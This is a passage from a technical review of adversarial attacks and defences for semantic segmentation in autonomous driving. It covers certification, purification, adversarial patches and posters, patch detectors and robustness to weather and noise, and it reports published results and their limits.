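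An ℓ∞ guarantee does not imply the ℓ2 one either. The ℓ2 certificate covers a change of 0.17, or 43 colour steps, to a single colour value, which exceeds an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Fischer and colleagues note that SegCertify can work with other norms, but each needs a different kind of noise and its own formula for the radius.

Some probabilistic guarantees do not cover attackers. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) draws random perturbations from a chosen set, records how the network's scores change, and calculates bounds on them. On Cityscapes, 921 samples gave bounds that hold for at least 99% of perturbations drawn in the same way, with 99.7% confidence. This took 3.5 minutes on average. But an attacker does not draw perturbations at random, and all the damaging ones could lie in the remaining 1%. The method is better suited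 to natural variation that an engineer can describe statistically.

### Cleaning the image first

Input cleaning tries to remove the perturbation from an image before it reaches the segmentation network, which stays unchanged. *DAPAS* (Cho, Jun and colleagues, 2019) trains a denoising autoencoder to do this, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it without noise. Its training images contain random noise, so it needs no attacked images.

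On PASCAL VOC, the autoencoder lowered clean mIoU only from 78.4% to about 76.4%. Under FGSM at a radius of 0.032, its best version raised mIoU from 38.0% to 43.4%. Multi-step attacks reduced the undefended network's mIoU further, to 10.3%, but Cho and colleagues found their perturbations easier to remove. This may be because multi-step perturbations are often smaller overall than FGSM's.

However, Cho and colleagues computed the attacks on the segmentation network alone, so their results only cover attackers who do not know about the autoencoder. An attacker who does know can run PGD through both networks, because an autoencoder has gradients like any other network.

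Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, clean the image by frequency. They found that attacks on ICNet, a fast segmentation network, left a grid-like pattern in the image's frequency spectrum. The pattern was nearly the same for every Cityscapes image and changed little with the type of attack, but it differed between networks. A Wiener filter multiplies each frequency by

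G = |X|² / (|X|² + |R|²)

where |X|² is the power of the clean image at that frequency and |R|² is the power of the perturbation. If the image is nine times as strong as the perturbation, the filter keeps 90% of the amplitude. If the perturbation is nine times as strong, it keeps 10%. The defender averages G over attacked training images once, and the vehicle then needs only a Fourier transform, a multiplication and the reverse transform for each frame.

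Kapoor and colleagues report that the filter beat five other cleaning methods, including JPEG compression and median blurring. Unlike Cho and colleagues, they also tested an attacker who knows about the cleaning step. The attacker used BPDA, which approximates the gradient of steps that are hard to differentiate. But a fixed Wiener filter is linear, so an attacker can compute its exact gradient and concentrate the perturbation in frequencies the filter keeps. Their attack also ran for only 20 steps, too few for a reliable test.

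### Purifying LiDAR data

LiDAR sensors measure distance with laser pulses, and many networks segment the result as a range image, in which each pixel holds a distance. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) presents DU-AP, a purifier for such images. DU-AP alternates between two steps five times. One step keeps the image close to the measured data and the values of neighbouring pixels similar, and the other applies a small denoising network. DU-AP has about 50,000 parameters, compared with 4 million in the segmentation network and 5 million in ATOP, a competing purifier based on a generative network.

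Gkillas and colleagues tested DU-AP on two public datasets and on recordings from a 20-minute city drive. They made the recordings with a demonstration vehicle that carried a 16-channel LiDAR and an embedded Nvidia Jetson Orin computer. The table shows mean IoU in percent at the middle of three attack strengths. The final column shows the share of the lost IoU that DU-AP restored.

| Data | Clean | Attacked | Adversarial training | ATOP | DU-AP | Loss restored by DU-AP |
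|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticPOSS | 52.7 | 36.5 | 43.1 | 44.5 | 46.0 | 59% |
| SemanticKITTI | 64.7 | 46.9 | 55.7 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 70% |
| Demonstration vehicle | 100 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 41.2 | 43.7 | 12% |

The vehicle's recordings had no human labels, so Gkillas and colleagues used the network's own predictions on clean data as the ground truth, which makes the clean score 100% by definition. DU-AP was the best defence on the vehicle, but it recovered only about an eighth of the score lost to the attack. Gkillas and colleagues attribute the network's greater vulnerability on the vehicle to its training on data from a different sensor and place.

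Averages also hide differences between classes. On SemanticPOSS, DU-AP raised the IoU for people from 67.1% to 74.3%, close to the clean IoU of 76.5%. For cars, it reached only 54.7%, compared with 67.1% for adversarial training.

The low parameter count makes DU-AP more practical for a vehicle than most camera purifiers, although Gkillas and colleagues give no running time in milliseconds. As in Cho and colleagues' work on camera images, the attack targeted the segmentation network and not the purifier, so the purifier was not tested against an attack aimed at it. The attack also edited the range image directly, which requires access to the vehicle's internal data. Perturbing the three-dimensional points before conversion did only about half as much damage, so an attacker without that access would have a harder task.

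### Second tasks, second networks and consistency checks

A network that learns several tasks may rely less on patterns that are useful for only one. In *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, Klingner and colleagues (2020) trained segmentation together with depth estimation, which predicts each pixel's distance from the camera. The depth task is self-supervised, so it needs no hand-made distance labels. They report better robustness to both noise and attacks. A developer can remove the depth output after training to keep the on-board computation unchanged, but an attacker can still run PGD on the mask.

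A vehicle that keeps the extra outputs can compare them. Bär and colleagues have studied redundant teacher-student systems, in which student networks learn to imitate a teacher and the system combines their masks. The vehicle can also check consistency across tasks. If the mask labels a region as flat road but the depth map shows a vertical surface there, at least one of them is wrong.

Detection does not restore the correct mask, so the vehicle also needs a safe response to an alarm. False alarms must be very rare, because at 30 frames per second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of frames would raise one about every three seconds.

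The main objection is that a white-box attacker can target every part at once. With two networks and a detector, the attacker would maximise

L₁(x + δ) + L₂(x + δ) − λ · D(x + δ)

where L₁ and L₂ are the networks' losses, D is the detector's alarm score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. PGD works on this sum as it does on a single loss, although each step takes more computation. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods for image classifiers, and *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* made a similar case against combining defences.

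Fooling all the parts consistently is still harder than fooling one, and the damage may be smaller for the same radius. Students that imitate a teacher probably add little difficulty, since attacks often transfer even between networks trained separately. Comparing a camera with a LiDAR should add more, because the attacker would have to manipulate both sensors.

### Training on robust features only

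Another idea is to change the data so that ordinary training produces a robust network. The theory is that images contain two kinds of features that help predict the class: robust features, which remain useful under attack, and non-robust features, which an attacker can easily alter. Removing the non-robust features should stop a network from learning them.

Deoli, Vierling and Kumar (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks*, tried this on 1,442 images of forests and tracks, combined from two datasets. They first trained U-Net and LinkNet, two segmentation networks, on PGD attacks. To rebuild a training image x, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and changed it until the robust network's internal features matched those of x:

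x_R = argmin over z of ‖g(z) − g(x)‖₂

Here g gives the output of the robust network's second-to-last layer. Since that network should make little use of non-robust features, the new image should contain few of the non-robust features in the original. Deoli and colleagues paired each new image with the original labels and trained new networks normally on these pairs.

The networks reached an IoU of 68–72% on the rebuilt training images but only 57–60% on the original validation images, compared with 69% after normal training. Their validation loss was between 2.0 and 2.4, while normal training gave less than 0.4. The masks looked poor, and Deoli and colleagues call the results misleading. They suggest that the dataset was too small and that off-road classes, such as different ground surfaces, are too ambiguous.

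The networks trained on the rebuilt images were not attacked, so the experiment gives no evidence that the method improves robustness. The method would not replace adversarial training in any case, because building the dataset requires an adversarially trained network. It could save computation only if many developers reused the dataset.

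## Does the robustness carry over to patches and objects in the road scene?

Adversarial training at a radius of 8/255 gives no assurance against an adversarial patch, a printed or pasted image region that covers a small area but may have any colours. Two connected studies from 2022 tested patches on fast segmentation networks for driving. The patches had large effects in digitally edited images and much smaller ones in a driving simulator, while a patch printed as a poster caused mostly local errors. The networks had not been adversarially trained, so the results do not show whether such training helps.

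### What changes when the attacker has to print

An attacker who can edit the camera feed can compute a new perturbation for every frame, while someone who hangs a poster beside the road has to choose one pattern in advance that works as the car approaches, from different angles and in changing light. Printing and photographing the pattern also blur its fine detail. But an attacker using a poster can change the colours inside it as much as the printer allows and needs no access to the car's electronics.

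Distance has a large effect because it determines how much of the image the patch fills. In CARLA, an open driving simulator, the default camera has a 90-degree field of view. For an image of 1024 × 2048 pixels, a flat surface of A square metres that faces this camera from Z metres away fills a share of about

A / (2Z²)

A 1 m × 2 m poster fills 0.25% of the image at 20 m, 1% at 10 m and 4% at 5 m.

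### Why the training radius does not cover a patch

A patch that changes a colour value from 0.2 to 0.9 changes it by 0.7, more than 22 times the usual radius, so training at the usual radius never includes such an image. Including every possible patch would require a radius of 1, which would let the attacker replace the whole photograph. Resistance to patches also does not imply resistance to small changes spread over every pixel.

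A simplified calculation shows how far the ordinary radius could help. Suppose a pixel's gain g, the score of its true class minus the best rival score, were exactly linear in the image. To resist every perturbation within ε, the network must satisfy

ε · ‖∇g‖₁ ≤ g

A patch can change each value by at most 1. If a share s of the total absolute gradient lies inside the patch, the patch can lower the gain by at most s · ‖∇g‖₁, which is no more than (s/ε) · g. The label is therefore safe if s ≤ ε, which is about 3.1% when ε = 8/255.

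A linear network with true robustness at 8/255 would thus resist some small patches. A patch of 300 × 600 pixels fills 8.6% of a full Cityscapes image, so it could exceed the limit even if the gradient were spread evenly. Real networks are also far from linear over changes as large as 0.7, and adversarial training constrains them only within about 0.03 of each training image, so they may lack even this modest protection.

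### One perturbation for every image

Universal perturbations are an intermediate case. They make small changes to the whole image, as ordinary digital attacks do, but each one is a single pattern that, like a poster, has to work on images the attacker has never seen.

Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, computed such patterns for FCN-8s, an early segmentation network. They used Cityscapes images at half width and height, on which the network's clean mIoU was 64.8%. The attack resembles PGD but averages the gradient over many training images before each of its 60 steps.

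The attack had two goals. The first was to make the network output the same mask, taken from an unrelated street, for every image. The second was to remove all pedestrians from the mask and leave the rest unchanged. For the second goal, the target mask gave each pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest pixel outside the pedestrian areas. The attack also weighted pedestrian pixels heavily, because otherwise it hid only 41% of them.

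| Radius | Pixels matching the unrelated mask (%) | Pedestrian pixels hidden (%) | Other pixels unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.9 | 34 | 94 |
| 5/255 | 80.3 | 81 | 85 |
| 10/255 | 91.0 | 92 | 86 |
| 20/255 | 96.3 | 93 | 87 |

These results are for validation images that were not used to compute the patterns. Some of the agreement in the second column would exist without an attack, because most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. This does not affect the pedestrian results, because Metzen and colleagues counted only pixels that the network had labelled as pedestrian before the attack.

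The pattern for hiding pedestrians also hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels in CamVid, another driving dataset. On a different network, PSPNet, the pattern for the unrelated mask reduced mIoU from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the output did not resemble the intended mask. An attacker without access to the target network could therefore cause widespread errors but not control what they were.

A network that withstands every perturbation up to 8/255 also withstands a universal one at 5/255, so ordinary adversarial training covers this threat in principle. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) also lists a defence designed specifically for universal perturbations, shared adversarial training, which other researchers have proposed for segmentation. But Metzen and colleagues point out that their attack still needs precise control of the digital image, which a poster cannot provide.

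### How to make a patch for a moving camera

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues attacked three networks fast enough for use in a car (ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet) and, for comparison, the slower PSPNet. A follow-up, *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022), added pairs of patches, attacks on chosen classes and a detector.

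To make one pattern work in many views, they used a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). At each step, the attack pastes the patch into training images with random changes in size, position and noise, then adjusts it to raise the average loss:

δ* = argmax over δ of E[ L(f(x̃), y) ]

Here δ is the patch and x̃ is an image with the altered patch pasted in. On Cityscapes, the patch varied in size between 80% and 120% and stayed fairly close to the centre of the image. Each patch took 200 passes through 250 training images.

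Cross-entropy again gave too much weight to pixels that were already wrong, as it does in PGD attacks on whole images. Nesti and colleagues left out the pixels under the patch and split the rest into those the network still labelled correctly and those it did not. They scaled the two gradients to the same length before combining them:

γ · ∇L_correct / ‖∇L_correct‖₂ + (1 − γ) · ∇L_wrong / ‖∇L_wrong‖₂

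In the version used for the main results, γ is the share of pixels still classified correctly. If 90% are correct, those pixels get 90% of the weight, and their weight falls as the attack succeeds. SegPGD shifts the weight in a similar way, but on a fixed schedule. In a test on ICNet, the new loss converged after about 25 passes, while attacks with ordinary cross-entropy were still improving after 200.

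A printable patch also needs smooth colours. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues' *Supplementary material for the paper "Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation"* (2022) describes a penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring pixels. The team found this penalty crucial for real-world use, but found a second penalty, for colours outside the printer's range, unnecessary.

### Patches pasted into Cityscapes

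The table shows Rossolini and colleagues' results for their largest patches, which cover about 8.6% of the image, either as one rectangle or as two smaller ones. The mIoU (%) is calculated only on pixels outside the patches. The random patches contain unoptimised noise, so their results show how much damage comes from just covering part of the scene.

| Network | Clean | One random patch | One optimised patch | Two random patches | Two optimised patches |
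|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78 | 75 | 43 | 68 | 21 |
| BiSeNet | 69 | 65 | 22 | 60 | 20 |
| DDRNet | 78 | 76 | 53 | 72 | 35 |

Two patches did more damage to ICNet and DDRNet than one patch of the same total area at every size tested. For BiSeNet, two patches did slightly more damage only at the largest size. A street with several billboards may therefore give an attacker more opportunity than a street with one large billboard.

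PSPNet, the network used in most Cityscapes studies of adversarial training, was much more fragile. In Nesti and colleagues' tests, it scored 67% mIoU with a random patch of the largest size and 1% with an optimised one. This is probably because PSPNet combines features from the whole image to interpret each part, so a patch can affect distant pixels. In the other networks, most of the errors stayed near the patch.

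Hiding a chosen class was harder. Rossolini and colleagues first optimised a separate pair of patches for each image, which reduced pedestrian IoU on DDRNet from 65% to 26%. When they used one pair for all validation images, pedestrian IoU fell only from 89% to 88%. The two starting values differ because the team averaged over different images. The universal perturbation on FCN-8s had hidden 92% of pedestrian pixels, but it could alter the pixels on and around every pedestrian.

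Road was an easier target. One pair of patches designed to make DDRNet label road as pavement reduced its road IoU from 98% to 12% across the validation set. The same kind of attack reduced BiSeNet's road IoU to 37% but left ICNet's at 94%.

Patches also transferred poorly between networks. On Cityscapes, a medium-sized patch made for PSPNet reduced PSPNet's mIoU to 23% but left ICNet at 65%, only two points below its score with a random patch. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found weak transfer between real-time networks. In that study, errors stayed local in convolutional networks but not in vision transformers, whose attention layers connect distant parts of the image, so the local errors in the 2022 tests may not be typical of newer networks.

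### Billboards in a simulator

Nesti and colleagues placed three billboards in a CARLA town and fine-tuned the networks on simulated images. The simulator supplies the exact positions of the camera and the billboard, so they could also replace EOT's random placement with the correct perspective for each view. They call this a scene-specific attack. It suits an attacker who wants to affect cars at one corner and can build a digital model of that corner.

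After optimising each patch, the researchers attached it to the billboard in the CARLA simulator and collected new images, so that the patch was rendered with the rest of the scene. Each patch had 150 × 300 pixels and measured 3.75 m × 7.5 m. The table compares the average drop in mIoU beyond that caused by a random patch, calculated from the researchers' results for the three fast networks.

| Setting | Patch | Average further drop in mIoU (points) |
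|---|---|---|
| Pasted into Cityscapes | Fixed position, no random changes | 19.3 |
| Pasted into Cityscapes | EOT | 12.7 |
| Rendered in CARLA | Fixed position, no random changes | 0.4 |
| Rendered in CARLA | EOT | 4.7 |
| Rendered in CARLA | Scene-specific | 5.7 |

The most damaging digital patches lost almost all their effect in simulation, while EOT patches lost a little under two thirds of theirs. These losses are only a rough measure of how much the three-dimensional setting weakens a patch, because the networks, scenes and apparent patch sizes also changed.

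Some patches did more damage than the averages. At one billboard, a scene-specific patch lowered BiSeNet's mIoU by 13 points compared with a random patch, and at another, such a patch lowered DDRNet's by the same amount. In two of the nine combinations of network and billboard, the loss was two points or less. When Rossolini and colleagues used two full-size billboards, scene-specific patches lowered mIoU by an average of 7.2 points compared with random ones, while EOT patches lowered it by only 1.0. Precise placement therefore matters more when two patches are used together.

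Patches can be placed on the road as well as on billboards. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) disguises them as manhole covers to attack both depth estimation and segmentation, and reports that they worked in a simulated driving scene. A patch on the road could be more dangerous than one beside it, because even a local error would fall in the vehicle's path.

### A printed poster

For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues recorded 1,000 images with a dashboard camera, optimised an EOT patch against ICNet and printed it as a 1 m × 2 m poster. Unlike a random poster, it altered a significant area of the mask, but it left distant parts unchanged. The effect grew as the car approached.

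The images of the printed patch had no human labels, so mIoU can't be calculated for them or compared with the digital version. Rossolini and colleagues instead covered the poster with white pixels in each frame and compared the segmentations of the original and covered frames outside that area. In the earlier frames of the approach, fewer than 15% of the pixels outside the poster changed label. More changed when the poster was close.

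The poster was also much smaller than the simulated billboards, at 2 square metres instead of 28. Through CARLA's default camera, it would have to be less than a third as far away as a billboard to fill the same share of the image. The team used this size because larger prints are expensive, and noted that a real attacker could legally rent a bigger billboard. A weak result from one small poster and one network is therefore not good evidence that printed patches are harmless.

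Some evidence comes from outside driving. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes a patch that was optimised in simulation, printed and attached to a real blue cylinder. The patch made the network label the cylinder as a cube. The scenes contained only simple shapes and the patch was on the target itself, so the attack was easier than changing the label of a pedestrian far from the patch.

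More recent physical tests seem to have mostly targeted tasks other than segmentation. The table of visual attacks in *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists three attacks on segmentation, all digital, while its physical attacks target classifiers, detectors and trackers. The table is incomplete, since it omits the 2022 poster tests.

### Would an adversarially trained network do better?

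Nesti and colleagues used weights published by the networks' developers and do not describe any of the networks as adversarially trained. The follow-up used the same three fast networks. So neither study tests whether adversarial training at 8/255, with one step or several, reduces the effect of a patch.

The closest evidence for segmentation comes from SegPAR, the label-only attack that completely changes a few per cent of the pixels. On Cityscapes, DDC-AT networks resisted it much better than ordinary networks, which suggests that training on small changes can help against large changes to a few pixels. But SegPAR changes scattered pixels and works without gradients, while a patch attacker can use gradients to optimise a patch for hours before printing it.

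Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2020) found in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* that PGD-trained image classifiers had very little resistance to attacks such as stickers on stop signs. Training on images with small adversarial rectangles worked much better. These networks assigned one label per image, so the result may not carry over to segmentation.

For segmentation, training on patches would replace the usual inner maximum with

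max over p, l of L(f(A(x, p, l)), y)

where A pastes a patch with content p at location l. Each gradient step takes about as much computation as a step of PGD, but the attack also has to find a damaging location. If it tried ten locations with seven steps each, it would need 70 gradients per image instead of seven. Random locations would avoid this search but would give weaker training examples.

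A direct test would take much less work than training a new network, because Nesti and colleagues have published their attack code and DDC-AT weights are available for PSPNet. The largest EOT patch left an ordinary PSPNet with an mIoU of only 1%, so even modest protection from adversarial training would be easy to see. The test should also include a network trained only on attacked images, because networks trained on half clean and half attacked images fail under strong attacks at 8/255.

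### Looking for overactive features

Instead of making the network robust, a vehicle could try to detect patches. Rossolini and colleagues observed that effective patches cause unusually large values inside the network. Their detector works in five steps:

1. Read the feature values at the first layer where the network's parallel branches meet.
2. At each position, keep the largest absolute value over all channels.
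3. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, both measured on clean images.
4. Keep only values above the 99.9th percentile for clean images.
5. Add up those values and raise an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold.

For BiSeNet on Cityscapes, this score separated every patched image from every clean one. The detector left the mask and its clean mIoU unchanged and added only a small delay. HyperNeuron, an earlier method based on the same idea, added 20% to ICNet's running time and 50% to BiSeNet's.

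The team also attacked the detector by optimising patches to fool the network while keeping the feature values small. The detector caught patches optimised with at least 80% of the weight on fooling the network, but missed those with less weight at the same threshold. The patches hardest to detect did little more damage than random ones. Patches in a middle range, however, could escape detection and still do some harm.

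The printed poster caused smaller feature values than the digital patches, so the team lowered the detector's threshold until it wrongly flagged 1% of clean calibration images. The detector then caught the poster in two late frames but missed it in an earlier frame where several areas of the mask had changed. A false-alarm rate of 1% is also too high for a car's camera unless the system combines several frames.

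After an alarm, a vehicle could try to cover the overactive region and run the network again, but this detector does not do so. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found that simple white-box attacks broke most defences that try to clean patches from a classifier's input. Any method that covers suspicious regions would need to be tested against similar attacks.

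### Certificates against patches

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, introduced Demasked Smoothing, a method with a guarantee against every patch up to a chosen size. It hides parts of the image, fills the gaps with an inpainting network and segments each reconstructed image. It works with an existing segmentation network without retraining it.

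In detection mode, each copy of the image has one vertical strip hidden. The strips overlap enough that at least one completely covers any patch of the permitted size. For an image 2,048 pixels wide and a patch 200 pixels wide, ten strips of 400 pixels are enough. The copy with the patch hidden is the same as it would be without an attack. So if all the copies and the original network agree on a pixel's label, the patch cannot have changed that label unnoticed. Any disagreement raises an alert for the pixel.

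Recovery mode is meant to produce the correct label despite the attack. The method divides the image into columns and shows each column in only one of five copies, so the inpainting network must reconstruct about 80% of every copy. A patch no wider than a column can touch at most two columns and therefore affect at most two copies. If a pixel gets the same label in all five copies of the clean image, it will keep that label in at least three under attack, so the majority vote cannot change.

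Yatsura and colleagues tested the method on ADE20K with patches covering 1% of the image in detection mode and 0.5% in recovery mode. BEiT-B is a large transformer. The certified column gives the average share of an image's pixels that are both correct and guaranteed.

| Mode | Network | Clean mIoU (%) | Certified correct pixels (%) | False alerts on correct pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | BEiT-B | 53.08 | 63.55 | 20.04 |
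| Detection | PSPNet | 44.39 | 60.57 | 20.08 |
| Recovery | BEiT-B | 24.92 | 46.22 | – |
| Recovery | PSPNet | 19.17 | 44.90 | – |

Detection leaves the mask unchanged but raises alerts on a fifth of the correctly labelled pixels when there is no patch. Recovery lowers clean mIoU by more than half. The guarantees are also weaker for small classes. In detection mode with BEiT-B, the method guaranteed an average of 57.33% of the pixels per class across large classes, such as road and sky, but 32.55% across all classes. A patch can completely cover a small object, which no method can then recover from that image.

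Certifying the 2,000 validation images in detection mode took about two hours on five V100 data-centre GPUs, or 18 GPU-seconds per image. Recovery took about 11 GPU-seconds per image. To run detection on video from a 30-frame-per-second camera, a car would need about 540 such GPUs. Faster inpainting would help, but each frame would still require several passes through the segmentation network.

The permitted patch size is another problem on the road. By the formula for CARLA's default camera, the 1 m × 2 m poster exceeds 1% of the image once the car is within 10 m, and a 3.75 m × 7.5 m billboard exceeds it within about 37 m. A developer can choose a larger limit, and detection still worked fairly well at 5%, but recovery deteriorated as the patch grew to 2%. The guarantee for one patch also wouldn't hold for two separate patches. In recovery mode, two patches could affect four copies instead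 of two, so the method would need at least nine copies, each showing even less of the scene.

### Would the vehicle behave differently?

The effect on driving depends on where the wrong pixels are. A large error in the sky may have no effect, while a small one in the lane ahead could make the vehicle brake. DDRNet's road IoU of 12% is the most worrying result, because a planner that relied on that mask would have almost no road to drive on. But that attack used digital patches, and a vehicle might also have LiDAR or a map that contradicts the mask.

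Nesti and colleagues and Rossolini and colleagues measured only the segmentation masks, even in CARLA, and did not measure braking, steering or collisions. In a closed-loop test, a planner would use the mask to control the car, and its decisions would change the next camera images. Such a test could show, for example, whether a car that brakes near a poster keeps the poster in view and remains stopped, or whether the car passes the poster before the planner reacts.

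Research on 3D object detection shows that even a local effect can matter. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) designed posters that look like road surface but make a detector report a vehicle that does not exist. They digitally placed 2 m × 4 m posters 7 to 10 metres from the car. Six detectors reported a false vehicle within two metres of the poster's centre in 37–63% of attempts, compared with 1–2% without a poster.

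The false vehicle also has to persist, because a driving system may dismiss an object that appears in only one or two frames. At 50 km/h, a car covers the distance from 10 to 7 metres in about 0.2 seconds, or six to seven frames at 30 frames per second. A patch against segmentation would also have to work across consecutive frames, and average mIoU over separate images does not measure this.

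## Does adversarial training help with weather, noise and blur?

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more accurate on noisy and blurred pictures, but tends to make them less accurate on foggy or low-contrast ones. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether this is also true for the segmentation of street scenes. A developer who mainly wants a network that works in bad weather has options that take less computation. One is to train on street images edited to show adverse conditions, which needs no attack steps and has raised mIoU on real bad-weather images by about six points.

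### Worst-case damage and ordinary damage

Noise, blur, fog, snow and compression are common corruptions, meaning image damage that is not caused by an attacker. An adversarial attack keeps the image within a small radius of the original but changes it in the direction that most harms the network's predictions. Common corruptions often change the image much more, in a direction that does not depend on the network.

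A network that withstands every perturbation within the usual attack radius of 8/255 is not guaranteed to withstand reduced contrast or noise, because both can change colour values by more than that. Reducing an image's contrast to 40% around a mid-grey of 0.5 moves a colour value of 0.9 to 0.66, a change of 0.24, which is more than seven times the radius. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves about three quarters of all colour values by more than 8/255.

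Goodfellow and colleagues considered a weighted sum of n inputs. Changing each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. Random changes of +ε or −ε mostly cancel out and, if the weights are about equally large, typically shift the sum by only ε·m·√n. With 10,000 inputs, random changes would have to be 100 times as large to shift the sum as much.

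This is why a network can be robust to noise and still fail under attack. In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026), weak random noise hardly affected a version of SegFormer, a transformer network, but PGD cut its mIoU on Cityscapes to as little as 2.7% of its value on clean images.

The two kinds of robustness are still related, at least for Gaussian noise. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, cite a result by Ford and colleagues that errors under Gaussian noise imply the existence of small adversarial perturbations. If the decision boundary is flat and the noise has standard deviation σ, the distance to the boundary is

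σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)

Randomized smoothing uses this formula. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.23, while a typical noise pattern on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 5.5. If training doubles the distance to the boundary, the error rate under the same noise falls to about two in a million. Training that moves the boundary further away to resist attacks should therefore help with noise too, but the argument does not extend to fog.

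### The frequency argument

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained the different results for noise and fog by splitting images into frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies are edges and fine texture. Natural photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, so Gaussian noise, which is spread evenly over all frequencies, mainly drowns out fine detail. Many kinds of blur also remove fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change the low frequencies.

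Attacks on a normally trained classifier contain relatively more high-frequency content. Training on these attacks teaches the network to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which should make it more robust to corruptions that damage fine detail but less robust to those that damage broad patterns.

Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with the same ℓ2 norm. The normally trained classifier made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained one was much more robust at high frequencies but slightly worse at the lowest. When they added random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the normally trained classifier made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

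They also measured how much of each corruption consists of high frequencies:

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

Adversarial training tended to help more when a larger share of the corruption was at high frequencies. It can severely reduce accuracy when the corruption is mostly at low frequencies. On the strongest contrast corruption, it lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

Yin and colleagues also placed a filter that removed high frequencies in front of the classifier. It improved accuracy under noise and blur but lowered it under fog and low contrast. This makes the frequency explanation more convincing, because the filter produced the same pattern without any adversarial training.

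But frequency does not explain everything. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog, accuracy on the strongest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes this to the noise destroying the normal statistics of photographs. The noise was also random, whereas fog washes out a scene in a regular way.

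It is unclear how the argument would apply to street scenes. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide and usually shows one large object, while a distant pedestrian in a Cityscapes image is fine detail. A segmentation network also needs edges to place the boundaries between classes. Ignoring fine detail might therefore harm segmentation more than classification.

### A smaller radius works better for corruptions

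Earlier studies had mostly tested published robust classifiers without adjusting their training radius. Kireev and colleagues varied the radius and found that whether adversarial training helps depends on it. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and averaged its accuracy over 15 corruptions at five severity levels.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.1 | 74.6 |
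| FGSM at 1/255 | 93.3 | 82.7 |
| Ten-step PGD at 8/255 | not given | 73.8 |
| Single-step ℓ2 attack, tuned radius | 93.6 | 83.4 |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5 | 80.5 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2 | 85.0 |

Adversarial training with a radius of 1/255 raised accuracy on corrupted images by about eight points, while the usual 8/255 lowered it slightly. Kireev and colleagues explain that a larger radius makes the network less accurate on clean images, and beyond some point this loss outweighs the benefit on corrupted ones.

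Training at a small radius also takes less computation, because single-step attacks work as well as multi-step ones when the radius is small enough. Kireev and colleagues used single-step attacks at small radii, which doubled the computation of normal training, and switched to ten-step PGD only at 8/255 and above, to prevent catastrophic overfitting. But there is no particular reason to expect a network trained at 1/255 to withstand attacks at 8/255, so a developer may have to choose between robustness to weather, noise and blur and robustness to larger attacks.

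The share of adversarial images in training made little difference to accuracy on corrupted images. It did matter for attacks on street-scene networks, which had almost no robustness at 8/255 when half of their training images were clean.

There are reasons for caution about the eight-point gain. Adding plain Gaussian noise to half the training images did better on average than either kind of adversarial training, and generating the noise needs no gradients. The comparison somewhat favours noise training, because the test corruptions include Gaussian noise. Noise training also lowered accuracy on weather and digital corruptions, while ℓ2 adversarial training improved the average for every type of corruption. But accuracy on fog and contrast fell with both methods.

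Second, the gain almost disappeared on larger photographs. On corrupted images from 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was 47.5% with normal training, 47.7% with ℓ∞ adversarial training and 48.4% with ℓ2 adversarial training.

### Measuring corruption on street scenes

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother (2019) applied 19 corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images. Most came from an existing set for ImageNet, with five severity levels each. Kamann and Rother added three that imitate cameras more closely: noise that is stronger in dark areas, blur that grows towards the edge of a lens, and geometric lens distortion. All the networks trained only on clean images.

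The table shows some of their results in percent mIoU. Each figure is an average over severity levels, but the noise figures include only the three mildest.

| Network | Clean | Motion blur | Gaussian noise | Camera noise | Contrast | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
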